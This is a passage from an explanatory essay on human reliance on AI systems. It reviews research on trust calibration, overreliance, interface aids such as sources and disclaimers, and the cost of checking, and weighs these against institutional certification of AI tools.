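# Limits of Trust Calibration Through AI Interfaces and the Case for Institutional Warrant

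## What trust calibration and institutional warrant mean

Trust calibration means matching a person's confidence in an automated system to how well the system performs the task. The idea grew out of research on pilots, ships' crews and plant operators, and it has become the dominant account of how people should use artificial intelligence (AI) when they make decisions. Users should rely on an AI system only as much as its performance justifies, and designers help them judge this with interface aids such as confidence scores, source links, warnings and required checks. Critics argue that most users cannot make this judgement, and that organisations that test, certify, monitor, sanction or insure AI systems should vouch for them instead. Institutional warrant is this kind of backing, which does not depend on the user's own assessment.

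Suppose a woman types her symptoms into a chatbot and asks whether she needs a doctor. Later that week, a nurse at a clinic photographs the back of her eyes, and an AI tool that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for sale reads the images and reports whether she should see a specialist. She acts on both answers without understanding either system. The chatbot offers reasons and follow-up questions, so she seems to have plenty of information on which to base her decision. The eye tool offers only one line of text, but a regulator, a clinic and a clinician back it. Explaining what makes her reliance well-founded in each case requires separating several things that people don't usually distinguish when they talk about "trusting AI".

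### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review whose definitions later work on AI still uses, treated trust as an attitude. A person trusts an agent, human or machine, when she expects it to help her reach her goals although the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose if it fails. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whatever one's attitude to the system. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Lee and See pointed to operators who trust a piece of automation but leave it off because they lack the time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system she thinks little of. The woman at the clinic may dislike the thought of a machine reading her scan but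 have no other clinic to go to.

A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people do, and it may not measure the attitude well either. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and had them fill in the field's most common trust questionnaire. Its designers meant it to measure a single scale from distrust to trust, but the answers fitted two separate factors, trust and distrust, better. This suggests that someone who reports little trust in a system does not necessarily distrust it.

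The standard terms for poor reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring a system or to substitute its output for their own thinking. Disuse is neglect or underuse, often because of too many false alarms. As an example of misuse, Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the equipment's potential benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse is cited less often than the other two terms, but it matters here because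 Parasuraman and Riley place the fault with designers and managers rather than users, and recognize that abuse can lead to misuse and disuse.

Lee and See proposed calibration as the remedy for misuse and disuse, but they specified that a good average match between trust and capability is not enough. Trust also needs resolution, meaning that a large difference in what a system can do should produce a similarly large difference in trust. It also needs specificity, meaning that trust should attach to particular functions and change as conditions change. A chatbot might explain a prescription leaflet very well but be poor at deciding whether chest pain can wait until morning. A user who trusts it equally for both tasks will trust it too much or too little for at least one of them.

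### Appropriate reliance as two rates

Calibration concerns what a person believes, while appropriate reliance concerns whether she accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules New York's courts and bar associations have written for AI use, Williams (2026) reduced appropriate reliance to two measurable rates: how often a user accepts correct output and how often she catches incorrect output.

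Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, 90 right and 10 wrong, and a user responds to them as follows.

| | She accepts | She rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Output is wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

She accepts 85 of the 90 right outputs (94%) and 6 of the 10 wrong ones, so her overreliance rate is 60%. Her resolution is poor, meaning she has trouble telling wrong outputs from right ones, and more than half of her rejections are of right answers. She still looks well calibrated overall, because she accepts 91% of the outputs and the system is right 90% of the time.

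A single score would hide this. She handles 89 of the 100 outputs correctly (85 accepted, 4 caught), whereas a user who accepted everything would handle 90 correctly. Compared with that user, she avoids four wrong answers but rejects five right ones, so her checking is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does more than 1.25 times as much harm as ignoring a right one. It plainly does for a question about chest pain, but it may not for a question about which vitamin to buy.

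*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in real data. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. By design, the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed, so agreement carried no information about correctness. Participants still followed the advice more often when the display revealed that the assessments agreed, and behaved as before when it revealed that they disagreed. The display made people more likely to accept the advice but no better at telling whether it was right. Mishra and colleagues noted that team accuracy cannot reveal this, because it rises both when people accept more correct advice and when they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

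Researchers do not agree on one version of the measure. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used rates like those above, and another ten used a stricter pair that takes account of what the person thought before she saw the advice. *Knowing About Knowing*, a 2023 paper on people's illusions of their own competence, gives the formulas. Both count only cases in which the person and the system disagreed at the outset and one of them was right:

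- Relative AI reliance = cases where she dropped her wrong answer for the system's right one ÷ all cases where she began wrong and the system was right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases where she kept her right answer against the system's wrong one ÷ all cases where she began right and the system was wrong.

This approach does not count coincidental agreement as good judgement. However, it requires the user to commit to her own answer beforehand, and someone who asks a chatbot what her symptoms mean often hasn't formed one. The simpler pair of rates suits her case better.

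Either pair requires somebody who knows the right answer. This is manageable for an eye scan, since specialists can read the same image and the only choice is whether to refer the patient. For a medical conversation, the right answer has to be constructed. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK, used ten scenarios written for the study and asked participants to choose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. It scored each choice against the answer of three physicians, and scored the conditions that participants listed against a list that four other physicians had drawn up. People outside a study have no such answer key. Williams identified a further difficulty with drafted legal documents that also applies to medical advice. A reader can see a fabricated citation and check it,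 but nothing on the page points to a controlling case that the tool left out, so the user has to redo the work she gave to the tool to find the omission.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) criticised the concept of calibration itself. They argued that it assumes a right answer exists and somebody can know it, that the standard of judgement does not change, and that the options and goals are fixed before the system gives advice. In their example, a hiker follows a tool's correct recommendation of the shorter path and slips in a storm because that path has no trees to shelter her. She was right to trust the tool about distance, but distance was perhaps the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol accepted that calibration works for well-defined problems. Their criticism applies more strongly to the chatbot than to the eye tool, because a patient using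 a chatbot often does not know what to ask.

### Warrant and how it differs from confidence

The two rates describe a pattern of behaviour, but not why it holds or whether it would survive a change in the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines warranted trust by its cause. A system is trustworthy with respect to a "contract", meaning a stated or implied expectation such as "the answer will be correct" or "the tool will not discriminate by race", if it is capable of keeping that contract. A person's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. One can test this by making the system better or worse and seeing whether the person's trust changes.

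Jacovi and colleagues give the example of an attractive interface. Well-funded developers tend to build both good models and attractive interfaces, but the interface does not make the model accurate. If a user trusts the model because of its interface, her trust would stay the same if the model got worse, so it is unwarranted even when the model is right. Jacovi and colleagues accept that a trustworthy system can therefore attract unwarranted trust. A user who trusts such a system for the wrong reason may never be let down, but only by luck.

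Jacovi and colleagues described two routes to warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how a system reasons and finding that its reasoning matches one's own idea of good reasoning on the subject. A layperson facing an expert task has no such idea to compare it with, so even a clear explanation will not give her intrinsic trust. Extrinsic trust comes from how the system behaves under evaluation, whether on test sets, in records of its performance after release, or in the opinion of an expert who has examined it. They described extrinsic trust as "in essence, trust in the evaluation scheme". It requires both a trustworthy system and a trustworthy evaluation, one that a system could pass only if it can keep the contract.

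Institutional warrant is largely an organised form of extrinsic trust, and the idea is older than the debate about AI. Lee and See, drawing on earlier work on organisations, remarked that people trust engineers because of the education and regulation that govern the profession, whatever they know about the individual engineer. To apply the same test, suppose that the eye tool began to miss disease. The woman would not notice, but if the clinic compares the tool's reports with what specialists later find, or if the regulator withdraws products that fail, the clinic would stop using the tool and she would stop relying on it. Her reliance would then depend on the tool's quality because people she has never met check it. If nobody checks, the clearance leads her to trust the tool whether or not it works, just as the handsome screen led the other user to.

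Confidence can therefore exceed warrant or fall short of it. She may feel sure of the chatbot because it writes fluently and was right about her sprained ankle last spring, yet have little warrant for asking it about her heart. She may also have excellent warrant for acting on the eye scan without being able to name the regulator, the error rate or the study behind it. Most people rely on bridges and prescription drugs in the same way. An obvious worry is that a tool under real supervision and a tool with an empty certificate look alike to someone who cannot say what her warrant consists of.

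### Where the positions part

There are three positions on these ideas. The first is that interfaces can calibrate users' trust. Lee and See thought that displays and training could improve trust if they conveyed what a system is for, how it works and how well it performs, though they warned that making this information available would not be enough. Recent experiments give this view some support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the rate at which people missed errors in AI output depended on which kind of prompt to stop and think the interface had shown them. The second position, defended by the computing researchers Bran Knowles and John Richards, is that the public cannot assess AI system by system, so institutions must vouch for it. The third opposes both and holds that institutions cannot be relied on to vouch for AI, because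 certifiers may come to serve the firms they oversee, may make decisions that people should make for themselves, or may have already lost the public's trust.

The dispute is partly about facts. The case for interfaces depends on ordinary users catching a good share of wrong outputs in ordinary conditions. The experiments are weaker evidence on this than their number suggests, because 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices, and almost half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The case for institutions depends on approval being tied to performance, so that a worse product would have been refused approval or would since have lost it. It is also uncertain whether any evaluator can assess a chatbot, which people may ask about anything, in the way a regulator can try to assess a tool that reads one kind of image. The rest of the dispute is about who should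 bear the burden of the remaining errors. A user who must check everything herself either spends time checking or is harmed by the errors she misses. Having an institution check instead saves her that work, but leaves her exposed to mistakes that she had no part in and may be unable to detect.

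## The case for calibrating reliance through the interface

A user can learn from a certificate how often a system was right in testing, but not whether it is right this time. If the eye tool reads 90 of every 100 images correctly, its clearance applies equally to all 100, including the ten it misreads. A user who relies on the average alone can only accept every answer, including the errors, or reject every answer. To do better, she needs evidence about the particular answer in front of her, which interface aids are meant to provide.

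The user also knows things that testers do not, especially why she wants the answer and how much harm a mistake would do. A chatbot's advice that a pain can probably wait until morning is safer for a woman who lives beside a hospital than for one about to board a long flight. In Benk and Sokol's example, a hiker relied on a correct answer about distance and walked into a storm, and only the hiker could have looked at the sky. No evaluator can list in advance every purpose people will have for a general chatbot, so some of the judgement has to stay with the user.

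People and AI systems also tend to fail on different questions, so a person who can tell when to defer may do better than either would alone. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised trivia tournaments in which nine teams of experienced players worked with AI agents. For each part of a bonus question, a team agreed on its own answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two agents, and then gave a final answer. The teams' own answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a random pick between the two agents was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, more than the 77.6% that a perfect choice between the agents would have reached. The question writers aimed for questions on which people and AI would have different weaknesses, which favoured teamwork. Still, a team could not have worked out which answers to override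 from a ranking of the agents, however accurate.

### How the aids work

Confidence scores let the user accept high-scoring outputs and check low-scoring ones. This works only if wrong outputs get lower scores. In the trivia tournaments they often did not. On the few occasions when teams relied on the scores, they were right 52.3% of the time. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested lay people with a skin-lesion classifier that showed both how likely a lesion was to be melanoma and how closely the image resembled those the model had learned from. A low resemblance score is a warning that the image is unlike those the model learned from, even when its prediction looks decisive.

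Highlighting applies the same idea to parts of an answer. A language model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each one a probability. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, coloured tokens red when their probability fell below about 37% (a log probability of −1) and pink when it fell below about 61% (−0.5). This method is weak because the probabilities concern wording rather than fact. It can highlight a correct word because a synonym was also likely, and leave a false date unmarked.

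Explanations give readers reasons they can test for gaps. But a chatbot's explanation is normally a case for its answer, and may have little to do with how the model produced it. The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed et al., 2026) argues that this problem affects any explanation added afterwards to an opaque model. It reasons that an explanation that matched the model completely would make the model transparent, and that any other explanation is unfaithful to some unknown degree. It favors having qualified experts verify and certify a system's predictions instead. Source links partly avoid the problem because they take readers to a text that exists independently of the model.

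A cruder method is a standing disclaimer, such as the sentence Bo and colleagues added to every answer reminding users to verify the information. Because the sentence never changed, it could not show which answers were wrong, and any benefit depended on users checking for themselves. With abstention, the system withholds an answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. Users then don't have to decide whether to rely on that answer, but faults in the confidence score still affect which answers they see, and a threshold strict enough to stop most errors will also hold back some right answers.

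Cognitive forcing makes the user think before she can accept an output. She may have to commit to her own answer first, wait before an explanation appears, or work out the last step herself. The trivia format was one form of this, because it required users to answer first. Bo and colleagues tried another form they called the implicit answer, in which the chatbot supplied an argument or a calculation but left out the conclusion.

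### What checking costs

The early experiments on these aids were discouraging. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate, so that any benefit from teamwork would be visible. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers whether they were right or wrong, and the teams did no better than teams that saw only the answers. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but it also reduced reliance on correct predictions, and participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, and the losses came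 in decision-making tasks.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) proposes that this record reflects people's choices about effort, rather than laziness or bias that no display could change. A person given an AI's answer can accept it, ignore it and do the task herself, or check it. She weighs the effort of each option against what she would gain from being right. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking clearly easier than doing the task, and the explanations in the earlier experiments had not done so. Reading an explanation of an answer about a passage took roughly as much effort as reading the passage. Checking an AI's calorie estimates for each ingredient in a photograph of food was about as hard as guessing the total.

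Five studies tested the account with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, an explanation made no difference to overreliance. In harder mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance further, and so did higher pay for correct answers. In the last study, participants placed a higher monetary value on an explanation when the maze was hard or the explanation was simple.

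Mazes suit the theory unusually well, because following a proposed route is much easier than finding one. For many questions that people ask a chatbot, checking the answer isn't much easier than finding it. If the chatbot tells the woman that her chest pain is probably muscular and lists its reasons, she needs medical knowledge that she lacks to judge them. She can check an answer about the maximum dose of a painkiller in seconds if the chatbot shows her the line from the leaflet. On this account, defenders of interfaces need to claim only that designers can find or create cases where answers are easy to check, not that every aid works.

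### Less reliance or better judgement

An aid can reduce overreliance just by making people suspicious of every output. It improves their discrimination between right and wrong outputs only if it widens the gap between the share of right outputs they accept and the share of wrong ones they accept. The user in the earlier table accepted 94% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones, a gap of 34 points. If a warning lowered both figures by ten points, she would be more cautious but no better at telling right from wrong, because the gap would stay the same.

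Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied the effort of checking AI output in the kind of work that AI companies now sell to researchers and lawyers. They asked 162 people to check facts that an AI system had extracted from three science articles. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that a search algorithm rated most relevant, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer. Each correct judgement took an average of 45.8 seconds with the article, 33.0 with the paragraphs and 25.4 with the explanation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (85.7%, 83.1% and 80.8%), but the groups accepted 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5% of the answers respectively. We can use these averages to estimate roughly how often each group accepted right and wrong answers.

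Bo and colleagues measured both rates directly. They gave 400 people two logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in each of two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was as likely to be bad as good, and answered again. The table shows the LSAT results, which cover only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. The two experiments measure acceptance differently, so the gaps can be compared within each experiment but not between them.

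| Experiment and aid | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues: full article | 91% | 26% | 65 |
| Retrieved paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 65 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 60% | 38 |
| Bo and colleagues: no aid | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

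With the retrieved paragraphs, people were slightly more sceptical of all answers than with the full article, but they distinguished right answers from wrong ones equally well. They also took only about three-quarters of the time, which is a real gain. People were faster still with the AI explanations but missed more than half the errors. Average accuracy concealed this because they also accepted nearly every right answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to explanations in general, because Irons and colleagues used a small model and instructed it to justify each answer, right or wrong, while telling participants that a different AI would check it. A model asked to look for errors might have helped participants more.

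In the LSAT task, highlighting and the implicit answer both significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. Acceptance of right advice also fell, but the drop was not statistically significant. Both rates moved in the desired direction only with the disclaimer, and the ratio between them rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). This is odd because the disclaimer was the same on every answer. Bo and colleagues suggested that it added just enough friction to interrupt habitual acceptance. The result could also be due to chance, since it was the only significant improvement among twelve comparisons of that ratio across the two tasks.

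The results of the jar task did not support any of the aids. When the advice left out the final figure, the share of people who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. People who didn't see the figure also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who did. Across the LSAT conditions, participants gained more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one, which is the opposite of calibration.

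The evidence for source links is better. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot, and varied whether each answer was right, had an explanation and had clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the effect. Both explanations and sources made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

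The kind of explanation may matter more than whether there is one. Gor and colleagues reported that when an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to switch appropriately from a wrong answer. This is a correlation, because the AI agents wrote their own explanations rather than having citations assigned at random. Easier questions may have produced both better explanations and more obvious answers. Gor and colleagues also compared what predicted that an AI answer was right with what predicted that a team would choose it. Coherent reasoning and a sound grasp of the question were among the best signs of a right answer, whereas teams were drawn to quotation marks and to wording that resembled the question. Grounding in evidence was the only feature among the top predictors of both. Showing users evidence is therefore promising, but people who take quotations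 as a sign of quality will also trust a wrong answer that contains them.

### From the laboratory to daily use

The trivia players are the best evidence that people can learn to tell right AI answers from wrong ones. When their two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at the start of the tournament and 75.0% by the end. Teams could also mute an agent to stop it from answering on its own, and eight of the nine scored more points by doing so than they would have by leaving the agents on. But the players were enthusiasts who knew the game well, could argue with teammates, and had a score that showed how the agents were doing. Even with these advantages, when one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

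Ordinary users did not show the same improvement in Ventura and colleagues' experiment. The team asked 418 people, chosen to represent the UK population, to rate the skin-lesion classifier on 15 cases each. Beforehand, one group received little information about the system. Three others saw examples of its confident predictions, its unconfident ones, or both. A fifth also learned that rotating or blurring a photograph could change the result. Only this last disclosure affected how closely people's case-by-case ratings matched the classifier's measured performance, and its effect was inconsistent. The five introductions together accounted for about 3% of the variation in that match. Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were correct.

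By contrast, the set of cases that people saw accounted for about a third of the variation. Ventura and colleagues concluded that experience matters more than prior information. But part of the sets' effect comes from how calibration was measured. The classifier did better on some sets than on others, so someone who rated every case at 70 out of 100 would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another. The sets accounted for less than 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves. The experiment also recorded only ratings and estimates of accuracy, so it doesn't show whether learning about the classifier's limitations would have changed how anyone acted.

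Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, came closer to everyday conditions. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that supplied source links and was wrong half the time. Participants could use any website or other AI tool, and a browser extension recorded where they went. Eighty-two participants consulted non-AI websites on every question, and 63 never did. Whether people checked depended mostly on the individual, especially their general trust in chatbots, and hardly at all on whether the answer was right. The links in the chatbot's answers accounted for only 1% of visits to non-AI sites. When the chatbot was wrong, a friendly tone with emojis roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it.

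These results weaken the case for source links as chatbots usually present them. Kim and colleagues showed that links can improve discrimination when people have a few answers to assess, but links don't help readers who don't follow them. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, visiting ordinary websites did not predict more accurate answers. One likely reason is how they chose the questions. They had planned to use questions that chatbots were known to get wrong, but newer models could answer most of these. They kept one and wrote five more on which online sources conflict, using the most common misleading search result as the chatbot's wrong answer. Someone who checked would often have found the same mistake. If better models mainly eliminate the errors that a quick search would expose, the remaining errors will be harder to check.

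Better models also make caution less useful. In Bo and colleagues' LSAT task, highlighting made people 18 points less likely to follow wrong advice and 14 points less likely to follow right advice. If both mistakes are equally harmful, those estimates imply that highlighting helps only when more than about 44% of the disputed advice is wrong. Their figures also imply that about 70% of it was wrong in the experiment. Someone who asks a good chatbot about a subject she knows little about will usually face a much lower rate, and an aid that makes her doubt everything will then make her reject more right answers than wrong ones. An aid that helps her tell right advice from wrong has less of this drawback.

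The disclaimer in particular will probably become less effective over time. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment saw it on at most four answers, and the researchers expected that people would learn to ignore it, as hospital staff and pilots learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. Forcing people to commit to an answer first is harder to ignore, but also harder to impose on someone who opened a chatbot to save effort. Retrieved passages seem more likely to remain effective, because they reduce the user's work instead of adding to it, and users can read a passage printed beside the answer without following a link. Even so, participants in Irons and colleagues' experiment who had the passages accepted about a fifth of the wrong answers, though checking was their only task.

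## The objection that users lack time, expertise and feedback

In experiments on interface aids, researchers supply the material, pay participants for their time and know the right answers. Ordinary users have to find the evidence and the time themselves, and usually nobody tells them afterwards whether they judged well. Critics of interface calibration conclude that these users cannot do what the aids require. They claim that users get too little feedback to learn how reliable a system is, know too little to judge its answers, and have too little time to check them. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a programmer finds out within seconds whether code runs but may have no time to read it. A retired man may have a free afternoon to check advice about his heart but still be unable to judge it.

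### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the woman has used a chatbot for months and has never caught it in a serious mistake. If each answer has the same chance p of a serious failure, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, her chance of getting through n answers without a failure is (1 − p)^n. She wants to know the highest failure rate that her record leaves plausible. By convention this is the rate at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

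(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this result, known as the rule of three, one can be 95% confident after n trials without a failure that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to apply the rule when reporting new keyhole operations as free of complications. They looked at published series of appendix and gallbladder operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bound on the risk still ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

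The table applies the rule to someone who checks 20 answers a week and finds no failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Checked answers needed | Weeks, if she notices every failure | Weeks, if she notices half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 | 30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 150 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |

To bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000, she needs 3,000 failure-free answers, which takes her almost three years. If she notices only half of all failures, she notices them at a rate of p/2. Her record then limits p/2 to 3/n, so the bound on p is 6/n and she needs twice as many answers. She is also unlikely to know what share of failures she notices.

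These figures are too optimistic. The rule requires independent trials with a constant probability of failure, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* explains, and a chatbot's failure rate can change whenever the developer updates the model. If that happens every six months, she checks about 520 answers from each version, and finding no failures among them rules out only failure rates above about 6 in 1,000. The new version probably resembles the old one, so her earlier checks are still some evidence, but the guarantee no longer holds and she has to start counting again. Her questions also vary in subject. If only one of the 20 she asks each week concerns her health, she will need 58 years to check 3,000 health answers.

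Statisticians disagree about whether to treat a clean record as the only evidence. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that an analyst should also use prior knowledge, because ignoring it out of caution can lead to bad decisions. If the woman has read that the model did well on a set of medical questions, she can reasonably expect fewer failures. But most of her confidence then comes from whoever ran that test, and very little from her own use of the model.

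If a chatbot gets one answer in ten badly wrong, a user who asks it twenty questions a week will get about two bad answers a week. If she can recognise them, she will know within a fortnight that the chatbot is unreliable. Personal experience can therefore expose a bad system quickly, but it can't rule out rare, serious failures in a good one.

### Outcomes that never reach the user

Many failures are also hard to notice. If the chatbot advises the woman to wait until morning and she wakes up feeling better, the advice may have been sound or she may have been lucky. If it sends her to hospital and the doctors find nothing, the advice may have been overcautious or it may have been right. Some effects appear years later, after many other things have affected her health, and she will have no reason to connect them with an answer she has forgotten.

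Omissions are worse because, as Williams noted of legal drafts, they leave nothing on the page to check. A chatbot might correctly list a drug's common side effects but omit its interaction with another drug the user already takes. Every sentence in the answer would pass a check against a reliable source. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports a survey in which 68.0% of participants said they always verified factual content and 51.6% said the same of numbers. The errors that most often prompted them to check were mathematical mistakes and invented references. These are sensible things to look for, but unlike omissions, they all appear in the text.

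Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance independent evidence would justify. In their account, people accept fluent, convenient answers instead of verifying them, and each satisfactory exchange makes the next answer easier to accept. Severe failures may be too rare to correct the habit, so people may first notice the gap when an error does real damage. This is a hypothesis, since the paper is a perspective piece without new data, and its graph of reliance exceeding warrant is only an illustration.

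The rule of three helps to distinguish this debt from reasonable learning. After 100 checked answers without a failure, the woman has some justification for trusting the chatbot more than she did at the start, although the evidence is still consistent with a failure rate of 3%. Unchecked answers give her no such justification, so if she checks carefully for a month and then stops, her confidence may keep growing even though she has no new evidence.

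Some people are willing to stop checking an AI system's work after little experience with it. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tested a system that helps researchers review scientific literature and makes them approve its work at set points. After a short session, 22 of the 63 participants said they would trust its summaries and reports without further human checking. They might act differently in a real review, but they were postgraduates, researchers and industry professionals, who might be expected to be more careful than most.

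### Needing help and being able to judge it

The people who gain most from a chatbot's answer are those who don't know enough to produce it themselves, so they are poorly placed to recognise a wrong one. A cardiologist could spot a bad answer about chest pain almost at once, but she has little reason to ask a chatbot about it. This difficulty arises when people want advice, but not when they delegate a task they could do themselves. Someone who has a chatbot draft a letter she could have written can see whether it says what she means.

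A layperson can question the chatbot. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied two large collections of real conversations and distinguished checking an answer, for example by asking "Are you sure?", from challenging it with a correction or a competing answer. Challenging an answer usually requires some knowledge of the subject. A layperson can check an answer without that knowledge, but the reply comes from the same system that made the mistake.

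She can also look for signs of authority, which are easy to find but often empty. Among 368,644 answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation, Biswas and Lin detected language that invoked research, reports or experts in 31.9%, but a web address in only 1.33%. Their detector sometimes flagged harmless phrases, and correcting for that lowers the ratio from about 24:1 to about 16:1. Some links may also have been missing from the released records. Even a genuine link can reassure people for the wrong reason. Several interviewees in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) took the presence of sources as evidence that the AI had actively gathered supporting information, which they could believe without opening any.

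The burden of checking is heavier for some users than for others. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025), in *Alignment Debt*, surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, where models often have less information about local institutions and history. About a third of the users who could be classified reported outputs that were unreliable, irrelevant to where they lived or short of evidence. Of these users, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. So people who meet more errors seem to check more, although the answers are self-reported and the difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.037). Each check is also harder for them, because mobile data is expensive, connections fail and local reference works are scarce.

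Lack of expertise matters less when users can look up the answer, such as the dose of a painkiller in its leaflet. But a layperson can't look up whether her combination of symptoms is worrying, or whether the AI's answer left out the symptom that mattered. She would have to weigh the evidence as a doctor does, and careful reading won't let her do that.

### The price of checking

Privacy and computer security researchers met a similar problem before chatbots existed. Websites publish privacy policies so that people can decide which sites to trust with their data. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) estimated that an American would need roughly 200 hours a year to read the policy of every site she visited. It was therefore never realistic to assume that people had read the policies they consented to.

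We can make a similar estimate for chatbots. Say the woman gets 20 answers a week and each contains ten checkable claims. At the speed of Irons and colleagues' participants, she would spend about 95 hours a year checking them with the relevant paragraphs in front of her, or 132 hours with the full articles. The number of claims per answer is a guess, and the estimate leaves out the time needed to find the sources.

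Cormac Herley's *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) argues that people often have good reason to ignore security advice. If an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is six minutes per user per year. Advice that takes everyone more than about one second a day would then waste more time than it could save, even if it worked perfectly.

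The same reasoning applies to checking AI output. Suppose one answer in 100 is wrong, each check takes one minute, and the user catches half the errors. She then spends an average of 200 minutes for each error she catches. With a better model that is wrong once in 1,000 answers, she spends more than 33 hours. That much time isn't worth spending to avoid a bad recipe, though many people would spend it to avoid a dangerous dose of medicine. Some checking is therefore still worthwhile, but a general instruction to verify everything is bad advice, and it gets worse as models improve.

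Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider extended the criticism to a whole style of regulation in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). Lawmakers often require lenders, doctors and sellers to give people information and leave the decision to them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued that this mandated disclosure regularly fails because people don't read the information, don't understand it or can't use it. Each disclosure also looks like a small demand to the people who draft it, but the demands add up for the public, which receives all of them.

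Standing warnings on chatbots fit this description well, but other interface aids fit it less well. A privacy policy describes things that may never happen, on terms the reader can't change. A chatbot's answer concerns something the user wants to know now, and checking it may change what she does next. The comparison with disclosure is therefore a much better argument against telling users to be careful than against making a particular claim quick to check.

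### What people report and what the logs record

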